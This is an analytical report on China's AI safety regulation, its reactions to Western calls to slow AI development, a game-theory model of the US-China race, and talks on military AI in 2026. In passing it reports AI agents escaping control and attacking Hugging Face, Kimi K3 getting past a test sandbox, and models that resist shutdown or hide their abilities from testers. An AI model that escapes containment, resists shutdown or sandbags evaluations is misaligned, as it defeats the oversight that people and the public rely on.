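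Enforcement follows the same priorities. The labelling requirement and new rules for particular sectors drove its increase in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on a state-led benchmark that would address data leaks and false answers. Both problems affect users, but a model could do well on both and still disable its own shutdown script.

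The best argument that China could act quickly if it wanted to is that developers must already register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before launch. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China could use this process to stop a model like Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its ability to find security flaws. The Cyberspace Administration could do this without a new agency, but it would need new tests for deception, resistance to shutdown and hacking. The United States had no comparable licensing law in 2026, although it used export controls to similar effect.

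However, officials review a service only when its developer wants to launch it, so they would miss a model that escaped during training or internal tests. The July 2023 measures also apply to services, and that term doesn't fit well when a company uploads model weights for others to run. According to the Reuters report, the standards allow developers to commission an independent assessment but don't require one.

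Emergency planning is at an earlier stage. On 22 September 2025, a week after the second edition of the framework, TC260 published a practice guide on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls the guide a foundation for emergency response but notes that it does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. Much of this work rests on the Cybersecurity Law. A revision added AI to the law but, according to the newsletter, placed no new duties on AI developers.

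A guide written for data leaks and service failures would help only partly with a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* uses "catastrophe" to mean loss of life, injury or destruction on the scale of a major natural disaster. It describes an AI causing one by helping people with weapons of mass destruction or by copying itself beyond its creators' control. Officials can wait for a report of an ordinary incident and then grade the damage, but if an AI is copying itself, the damage may still be slight at the first report while the chance to stop it is already passing. OpenAI noticed its agents' break-in only after the victim had disclosed it. A useful plan would need a trigger based on what a model can do or has tried to do, and an official with the power to order a shutdown when that trigger is met.

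### Moonshot as a test case

In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, got past a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Reuters mentions the episode in one sentence, as evidence that Chinese models can evade controls on their access and actions, as American models have.

A British government institute found the problem, which is some evidence in favour of open access to models, since outsiders can discover things that a developer has missed or kept quiet. But a Chinese regulator had more legal power because it could demand an assessment before launch, although one focused on content would probably have missed an agent's ability to escape a sandbox. Reuters mentioned no action by Chinese officials against Moonshot. Under the guidelines of May 2026, they could have asked the company how it would detect and block such behaviour. The third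 edition of the framework, published a month after the test, describes advanced models breaking out of test environments, but it gives no name and attaches no penalty.

Moonshot took more care with its next model in one respect. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the potential improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking.

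The modest effect is unsurprising, because breaking into a computer takes general skill at reading code, planning and recovering from failed attempts, as well as knowledge of particular attacks. Filtering the data removes some of that knowledge but leaves most of the general skills, which developers are working hard to improve. Filtering also addresses misuse by people more directly than loss of control. A model with fewer hacking skills has a harder time escaping from a sandbox, but filtering doesn't reduce its tendency to try.

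The company published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release. Anyone with enough computing power can now train the model further on the material that Moonshot left out. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Moonshot compromised by releasing a less dangerous model to both attackers and defenders.

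Moonshot's reasons for doing this are unclear. Its stated aim was to limit misuse, and no published Chinese rule requires developers to filter cyberattack material out of training data. The company may have worried about its reputation after the British test, or about foreign customers. Officials may have raised the issue privately, since Chinese regulators often deal with companies informally. The framework may also have influenced the decision, as TC260 had warned five weeks earlier that AI was spreading the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Other companies were also taking steps at about the same time. Issues of AI Safety in China from September and October mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

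Despite Moonshot's caution, its Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A company can easily accept a lower score on a hacking test while its model still leads in general ability. Chinese developers would face a more serious choice if safety required keeping the weights private, or delaying a release while a rival went ahead, and no published Chinese rule in 2026 determined what they had to do in that case.

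## September 2026: how Beijing answered calls to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to delay their own progress for the sake of safety. He also asked Washington to keep the best chips away from China. Chinese officials and newspapers reacted within days, directing most of their anger at what he had written about China.

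### What people at American companies asked for

Calls for a slowdown had been growing since the summer. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

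On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was "acting responsibly". He accused both of sprinting to build "superhuman systems that can hack anything" without proper safeguards. The same day, the news outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. They said the technology was advancing much faster than expected, though they did not call the danger imminent. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) collects both reports.

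*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since roughly that summer, and OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them. He believed an extra year or two with current models to study could greatly reduce the risk.

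Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the appeal.

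The demands on China were much harsher. Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also asked it to crack down on chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, and to act against the distillation of American models. He wrote that together these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). He was therefore asking American companies to slow down together, while export controls slowed China even more.

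The American government was not persuaded. President Trump said on 14 September that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the country's lead. The next day Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

### Who answered for the state

On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave the reply with the clearest official standing. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him in English as criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In Xinhua's Chinese report, his words were 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading threat narratives of all kinds".

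The English makes Guo sound more dismissive of AI risk than he may have been. The journalist had asked him about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. A "threat narrative" could be a story about dangerous AI or about a dangerous China, and Guo did not say which he meant. Following the English, Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". But on the day Guo spoke, TC260 released the third edition of its safety framework, which warns that AI's progress may outrun human control.

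Guo also did not say whether China would slow down, or on what terms, which left the leadership free to decide later.

Some foreign reports attributed more to the Chinese government than it had said. Stan's headline says Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, but that phrase came from Global Times, a state-backed paper whose editorials are not government statements. Stan's article also says the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that Washington sought technological hegemony. According to Global Times, which Stan cites, the ministry was responding to American accusations of distillation, some days before the essay appeared.

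The Global Times attacked the essay several times in one week. One commentary, which Beijing Daily reposted on 13 September, compared Amodei's appeal to a call for "anti-involution" (反内卷), the official Chinese term for restraining ruinous competition between companies. It said the appeal had exposed what some people in American technology really wanted. An editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back and excluding it from global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. Xi had made a similar argument in July.

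A few days earlier, Global Times had reported the Anthropic researchers' warnings as ordinary news, and Guangming Online, another state outlet, republished the report on 10 September. Global Times became hostile only after Amodei combined a similar warning with a request for tighter chip controls, which suggests that its editors objected more to the chip controls than to the proposal to slow down.

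The essay was also badly timed. On 8 September, the day Coxon announced his resignation, three American security agencies accused six leading Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The same day, the deputy director of the CIA said that private Chinese technology companies were legitimate targets for spying. Hu Xijin (2026), in *美方是真急了* (roughly, "The Americans are really getting desperate"), described both events as signs of panic in Washington. Hu used to edit Global Times and does not speak for the government, but his commentary helps explain why Chinese readers were inclined to see an American safety proposal as another form of containment.

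### The State Security minister on American models

On 13 September *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, carried a long article on AI and national security by State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who has far more authority than a newspaper. It appeared a day after Amodei's essay, but a minister's article normally takes longer than that to write and clear, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) found no sign that the timing was coordinated. The article is therefore better evidence of what the security services already thought than of how they reacted to Amodei.

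Chen wrote that countries now compete over technology mainly in AI, and he called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). He wanted China to mobilize resources nationwide, rely on itself and keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. He also called for China to quickly build a complete system to prevent and control AI risks, and China Daily put this call in its headline (*Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

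Chen listed political security first among six risks. He warned that "hostile forces" could use generative AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale. He added that foreign intelligence services could use it to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.

The most unusual passage in the article named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen saw them as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and write malicious code. He considered them a potential danger to the systems that run China's critical infrastructure but did not say anyone had used either against China.

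Chen and Amodei both feared AI that can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Amodei feared agents that no person directs, while Chen worried mostly about people directing such a model against China. A slowdown would give engineers more time to deal with Amodei's problem but would do little about Chen's, because American companies would still control Mythos. A security minister with Chen's views would want China to have equally good models of its own, at least for defence.

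According to InternetUA, he also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might cite national security to impose technology controls, monopolize industry standards and build closed systems. Like Xi, he made this complaint in the same text in which he discussed the dangers of AI.

### Huawei and DeepSeek

Chinese company leaders were more willing to say that the Americans might have seen a real risk. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

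This is a strange conclusion to draw from a warning, because people who are warned of a danger don't usually speed up to find out whether it is real. Huawei also sells the chips that faster Chinese development would require. But Xu had a point that experience matters, because engineers learn about dangerous behaviour from models that are capable of it. Amodei made the same argument when he explained why a pause in 2023 would have achieved so little. Xu may have underestimated how far Chinese models had come, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a British test sandbox the month before.

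Liang Wenfeng, whose company openly aims at AGI, gave a more specific warning. He co-authored a DeepSeek paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. This was a change from his May meeting with investors, as recorded in the leaked minutes. Companies will not let an untrustworthy agent handle their accounts, so the problem is also a commercial one, and the paper does not prove that Liang shares Amodei's fear of catastrophe. Neither he nor Xu asked Chinese companies to slow down, and neither speaks for the state.

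### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two governments might both race even if both would prefer not to. Each side chooses to race or show restraint. A lead is worth 10, being left behind is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each side, whoever caused it. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If both sides show restraint, neither gains a lead and there is no catastrophe, so each gets 0. If both race, neither gets ahead, so each side's payoff depends only on the risk of catastrophe.

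Suppose a catastrophe, in which each side would lose 100 points, is 5% likely when one side races and 8% likely when both do. A side that races alone gains 10 points for its lead and loses an average of 5 to the risk, for a total of 5. The side left behind gets minus 15, and if both race, each gets minus 8.

Each side then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 5 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −8 rather than −15 if the rival races. So both race and end up with −8, although both would have had 0 if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without either side being foolish or malicious.

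If the risks rise to 20% when one side races and 25% when both do, racing alone brings 10 minus 20, or minus 10, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. A side that trusts its rival to hold back will therefore hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race, because minus 25 is better than the minus 30 from holding back alone. The main problem is then trust, because two sides that both recognize the danger will still race if neither believes the other will hold back.

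| Invented case | Both restrain | This side races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of 5% and 8% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −8 |
| Risks of 20% and 25% | 0 | −10 | −30 | −25 |
| Risks of 20% and 25%, for a side already behind | −15 | −10 | −30 | −25 |

With these payoffs, racing alone stops being worthwhile once its risk exceeds 10%. The Anthropic researchers were in effect saying that the real risk had become too high for a lead to be worth it. Xu, however, doubted that Chinese companies could feel the risk yet. If American leaders believed the higher figures and Chinese leaders believed the lower ones, China would race whatever the Americans did, and the Americans, expecting this, would race too.

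### What a freeze costs the side that is behind

So far the two sides in the game have been equal, but Chinese models are behind American ones. If both countries stopped where they were, the United States would keep its lead and China would have promised not to catch up. Suppose the side that is behind loses 15 in this case. That is more than the 10 it loses by falling behind in a race, because a country that falls behind in a race can still try to catch up.

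At risks of 20% and 25%, the side that is behind gets minus 15 from a freeze and minus 10 from racing alone, so it races even though it believes in the danger and trusts its rival to stop. The leading side can work this out and races too, because it prefers minus 25 to minus 30. The side that is behind would accept the freeze and keep to it only if its loss from the freeze fell below 10.

This makes chip access part of any bargain. China's losses from a freeze would depend partly on what it could do with the models it already had. With plenty of chips, its hospitals and factories could go on adopting AI while work on more advanced models stopped, so being in second place would hurt less. If better access to chips cut China's loss under a freeze from 15 to 8, it would do better by keeping to the freeze than by racing alone. Even if the United States gave up advantages worth 5 to make the sale,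 it would still get minus 5, compared with minus 10 from racing alone.

But the same chips can train new models. A Chinese laboratory that secretly broke the freeze would have a better chance of overtaking the Americans if Washington had just sold it the hardware. An agreement could reduce this risk by delivering chips in stages, or by favouring chips good for running models but poor for training them, although enough of them might still be used to train models.

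The game also gives a reason for export controls, which make cheating on a freeze less rewarding for China, though they also make the freeze itself worse for China. If a chip shortage reduced China's advantage from racing alone to 4, it would get 4 minus 20, or minus 16, which is slightly worse than the minus 15 it would get from the freeze. Controls could therefore make an agreement easier or harder to reach, depending on which effect is larger. The argument for them weakens over time if Huawei and others learn to make chips that are good enough.

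Inspection could also help avoid a race. The side that is behind prefers a freeze at minus 15 to a race at minus 25, so it would gain from an agreement that neither side could secretly break. That would require inspectors inside laboratories in both countries. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a version of this, and he called them the key to verifying any commitment. China has not proposed independent monitors of this kind, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and Chen's ministry seems very unlikely to welcome foreign ones.

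Amodei's plan offered China less than a freeze would, because he wanted the American lead to grow. If a widening gap had a payoff of minus 30 for China, it would prefer a mutual race, at minus 25, even to a perfectly enforced agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he still wanted Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. His position makes sense if export controls leave China with little to gain from racing, but otherwise he was asking China to help keep itself behind.

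### Would a lead be decisive?

The value of a lead is the most important number in the game and the hardest to know. Some American officials think it is almost unlimited. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that if China wins at AI, nothing else will matter. The theory is that a country with superintelligence would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no one else could resist it. According to this theory, the country could disable its rivals' computer networks and nuclear weapons and keep those rivals permanently subordinate.

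If a lead is worth 100 instead of 10, and being left behind means a loss of 100, racing alone at a 20% risk of catastrophe has an expected payoff of 80. A government that believed this would keep racing at any risk short of certain catastrophe, and offers of chips or inspections would be unlikely to change its mind.

Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but he doubts that passing some threshold of superintelligence would give China such an advantage. He said that people who work on nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. They have good reason, because nuclear powers hide some of their weapons at sea and keep many of the controls off public networks. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of the weapons on the first attempt, and even a small mistake by its AI could bring nuclear retaliation.

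Believers can answer that experts on existing weapons are poor judges of what a far more intelligent system might invent. They can also argue that a developer whose AI models improve each other might turn a lead of months into one nobody could close. This possibility is harder to dismiss than a perfect attack on nuclear forces. But even a country with much better AI would need time to build weapons and factories, and its rivals could respond in the meantime.

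If Sheehan is right, the race is much easier to stop. Suppose a lead is worth only 2 and being left behind means losing only 2. Even at the lower risks of 5% and 8%, racing alone brings minus 3, which is worse than the 0 when both sides hold back. Holding back while the rival races brings minus 7, slightly better than the minus 8 from joining in. Each side therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Coming second would also hurt China less, so Washington would have to offer it fewer chips to get a freeze.

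Governments act on what they believe, though, and both may keep racing even if only one believes that everything depends on winning. Suppose China thinks a lead is worth 10 and accepts the higher risks. It would hold back if it trusted the Americans to do the same. If it hears the US treasury secretary say that everything depends on winning, it will expect the Americans to race and will race too. Chen's description of AI as the main arena of competition can have the same effect on American readers.

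The belief that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive lead also makes it dangerous to be ahead. According to Hu, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China seems likely to reach AGI first. He concedes that a think tank does not make American policy, but Chinese planners would be careless to ignore the idea. Such a threat could discourage China from racing or persuade it to hide its progress, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

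### Suspicion of motives

Many of the Chinese replies focused on Amodei's motives for wanting a slowdown. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain in the short term by making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. He argued that a company that appears to control the future of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure", and investors will pay more for it. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings at the time. Some Americans had similar suspicions. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

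Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the calls could not be sincere because the same companies were still adding computing power and releasing new models. But this behavior could also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that sincerely wants everyone to stop will still race as long as the others do. An observer can therefore infer little about a company's motives from its racing, or from warnings it can issue without giving anything up.

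Another article in the paper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who see Amodei and his American opponents as two parts of one effort to contain China. Amodei and Johnson both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether American companies should slow down, and that decision affects the risk of a catastrophe that would also harm China.

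The charge of using safety for gain also applies to Beijing. When Xi called for human control of AI, he also complained about American restrictions, and TC260 lists export controls among AI's safety risks. If Washington accepted this view of safety, China would get better chips whether or not its models became easier to control. Americans have about as much reason to distrust Chinese safety talk as Chinese readers have to distrust Amodei's.

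In the game, this distrust is rational. Suppose the true risks are 5% and 8%, but the leading side says they are 20% and 25%. If its rival believes the warning and stops, the leading side can race alone for a gain of 5 and leave the rival with minus 15. A government should be slow to believe a competitor's warning, and should give more weight to one that involves some sacrifice by the speaker or that the government can check. Amodei's commitment to admit evaluators involved some sacrifice, since outsiders might find faults that Anthropic would rather not publicize, but it did not slow any model. Anthropic sacrificed very little by asking for tighter controls on a competitor.

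China could estimate the risk without relying on Amodei. Its standards committee had just described models that resisted shutdown and broke out of tests, and its engineers could run similar tests on Chinese models. Thorbecke suggests that companies and researchers in the two countries exchange safety information directly, without waiting for governments that may struggle to keep up with the technology. If engineers in Beijing and San Francisco could reproduce the same dangerous behaviour, they would find it easier to agree on the size of the risk, even if each side still suspected the other's motives.

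## Military AI and the talks with the United States, 2024 to 2026

China's leaders want AI to stay under human control, but also want their armed forces to use much more of it. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan makes "intelligentised" (智能化) warfare a priority for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), emphasising AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and the networks that connect them. Chinese diplomats have warned for years that military AI could cause miscalculation between major powers. China and the United States agreed on one part of the problem in 2024, and their leaders held three summits in 2026, but the two governments put very little about weapons in writing.

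### A faster kind of war

PLA planners describe modernization in three steps. A mechanized force has tanks, ships and aircraft. In an informatized force, networks connect them, so a ship can fire at a target an aircraft has found. In an intelligentized force, software also does much of the work of spotting targets, planning attacks and recommending weapons. Xi told the Party congress of October 2022 to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and the leadership repeated the demand in its recommendations for the new plan. "Speed up" (加快) is a much firmer instruction than "exploring", the word the plan uses for general AI.

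If software cuts the time between detecting a ship and firing at it from ten minutes to one, the ship has much less time to move or shoot first, but an officer who checks every step becomes the slowest part of the system. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a Center for a New American Security study of Chinese military writing, Elsa Kania (2017) found that some PLA thinkers expected people to become unable to keep up with combat between machines. A commander in that position must leave more decisions to software or accept being slower than the enemy.

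Other Chinese military writers doubt that the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that defence experts worried about the PLA's data, its networks and its ability to test AI systems. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat experience to use in training or checking such software.

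The Party may also have political reasons for caution. The PLA belongs to the Party, which prizes obedience in its officers. Machines may appeal to the leadership because they cannot plot against it, but a system that acts without orders could start a war the Party did not choose.

### What human control means for a weapon

In a December 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government wrote that weapon systems must remain under human control. It asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warned of strategic miscalculation. Such a miscalculation could begin if one side's software misclassified an exercise as an attack and recommended moving missiles. The other side's software might then detect the movement and recommend a strike, leaving officers only minutes to work out what had happened.

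China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is narrow, however. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets would fall outside this definition if an operator could still call it back. Few generals would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so a ban on such weapons would restrict the PLA very little. That year, China also said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

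### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' summaries, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and wanted military AI developed prudently and responsibly. The matching summaries make this the best-documented Chinese-American commitment on military AI, although it is a political statement and not a treaty.

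The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves room for AI in the systems that warn leaders of incoming missiles. Two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries had endorsed a broader document calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but China did not endorse it.

Those systems can be as important as the decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If an AI system gave such a warning with great confidence and the leader had ten minutes to respond, a person would still make the decision, but nobody would have time to check the evidence behind it.

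Neither country can confirm that the other keeps the promise, because nuclear command systems are among each country's best-guarded secrets. The promise is still credible, since no leader has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. We can infer much less from it about drones and missiles with conventional warheads, where speed is more tempting and mistakes are less catastrophic.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

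American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, with President Trump in office, the two countries agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 24 July, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with Washington to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI (Xinhua).

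On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The discussion was part of the trade talks, which Vice Premier He Lifeng led for China. Chinese state radio correctly called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, but did not mention the earlier AI talks in Geneva.

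For several days the two sides described the result differently. Bessent said they had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September, Guo Jiakun referred the reporter to earlier statements and to the responsible department, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology site. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

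China's record of the White House meeting that day does not support Trump's description. In Xinhua's summary, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He called for continuing the AI dialogue, jointly preventing malicious use, and keeping the technology under human control. Xinhua also reported that Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and that the countries should cooperate more on it.

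*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The talks and his position are easier to reconcile if the guardrails he rejects are limits on developers, because an alert system does not stop anyone from training a model.

The governments then published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, but neither defined what counts as an incident. The White House promised the next session "by November" and China's State Council "in November".

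The texts also used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China kept "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (Xinhua). Because the Trump administration used "super intelligence" for all AI, the name is no evidence that the governments had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

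The two governments discussed military matters separately from AI. China Central Television reported that their armed forces had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. An AI incident could fall under both sets of talks, for example if an AI agent broke into a navy's computers, and neither government explained which officials would answer the other side's call in that case.

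Chinese commentators wanted stricter rules for the channel. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will China and the US discuss at November's AI dialogue?"), which cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. It proposed that the November session define major risk and severe loss of control, and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Penalties would go well beyond the September texts. The article is not an official negotiating position, but it raises the right questions for a channel that was still barely defined.

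### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

In a New York speech on 10 November, before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

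Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump said both leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails. The last two outlets are minor, and neither government published a list of guardrails.

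Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, on television. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

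These promises differ in scope. A drone strike on one truck involves a military decision, but it isn't a major operation. The first version would require a person to take part in that strike, while the others might not. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who switches on a defensive system in the morning is involved in everything it shoots at that day.

China's published account does not contain any version of the promise. In Xinhua's summary of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributed this to Xi alone, did not mention weapons, and did not name the dialogue or the incident channel. The four Chinese officials it named at the meeting were civilians. It used "super intelligence" (超级智能) when reporting Trump's remarks but "artificial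 intelligence" for Xi's, which fits Beijing's position of respecting the American term without adopting it.

Diplomatic summaries leave out a lot, so the leaders may well have said what Bessent remembers. His account would go much further than the Lima sentence if Beijing confirmed it, but so far it comes only from the US government.

| Subject | American account | Chinese record | What exists in writing |
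|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use them | The same | Matching sentences in two summaries |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Next session "by November" | Next session "in November" | Nearly identical texts |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | A commitment to set it up, with no published procedure |
| The term "super intelligence", September 2026 | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording | Conflicting accounts |
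| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans always involved | A general call by Xi for human control of AI | No joint text |

There has been little visible progress since the summit. Xinhua reported that both sides would draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which could give the AI commitments more detail. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") that the governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The news outlet Caixin, which published his article, still described the next session as due that month, and it is unclear whether officials held it on time. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military promise would work. Trump and Xi were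 due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than a missile

Arms control treaties rely on counting large objects. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines, and the New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspection visits a year to the other's bases. Hiding an extra missile also means hiding its factory, launcher and crew. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China never joined it, and in July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

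An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who finds one copy cannot show that there are no others. Examining the file does not show what the model can do, and TC260 has warned that a model may hide its abilities from testers. The same model can help a hospital or plan an air raid, so finding it does not prove a military purpose.

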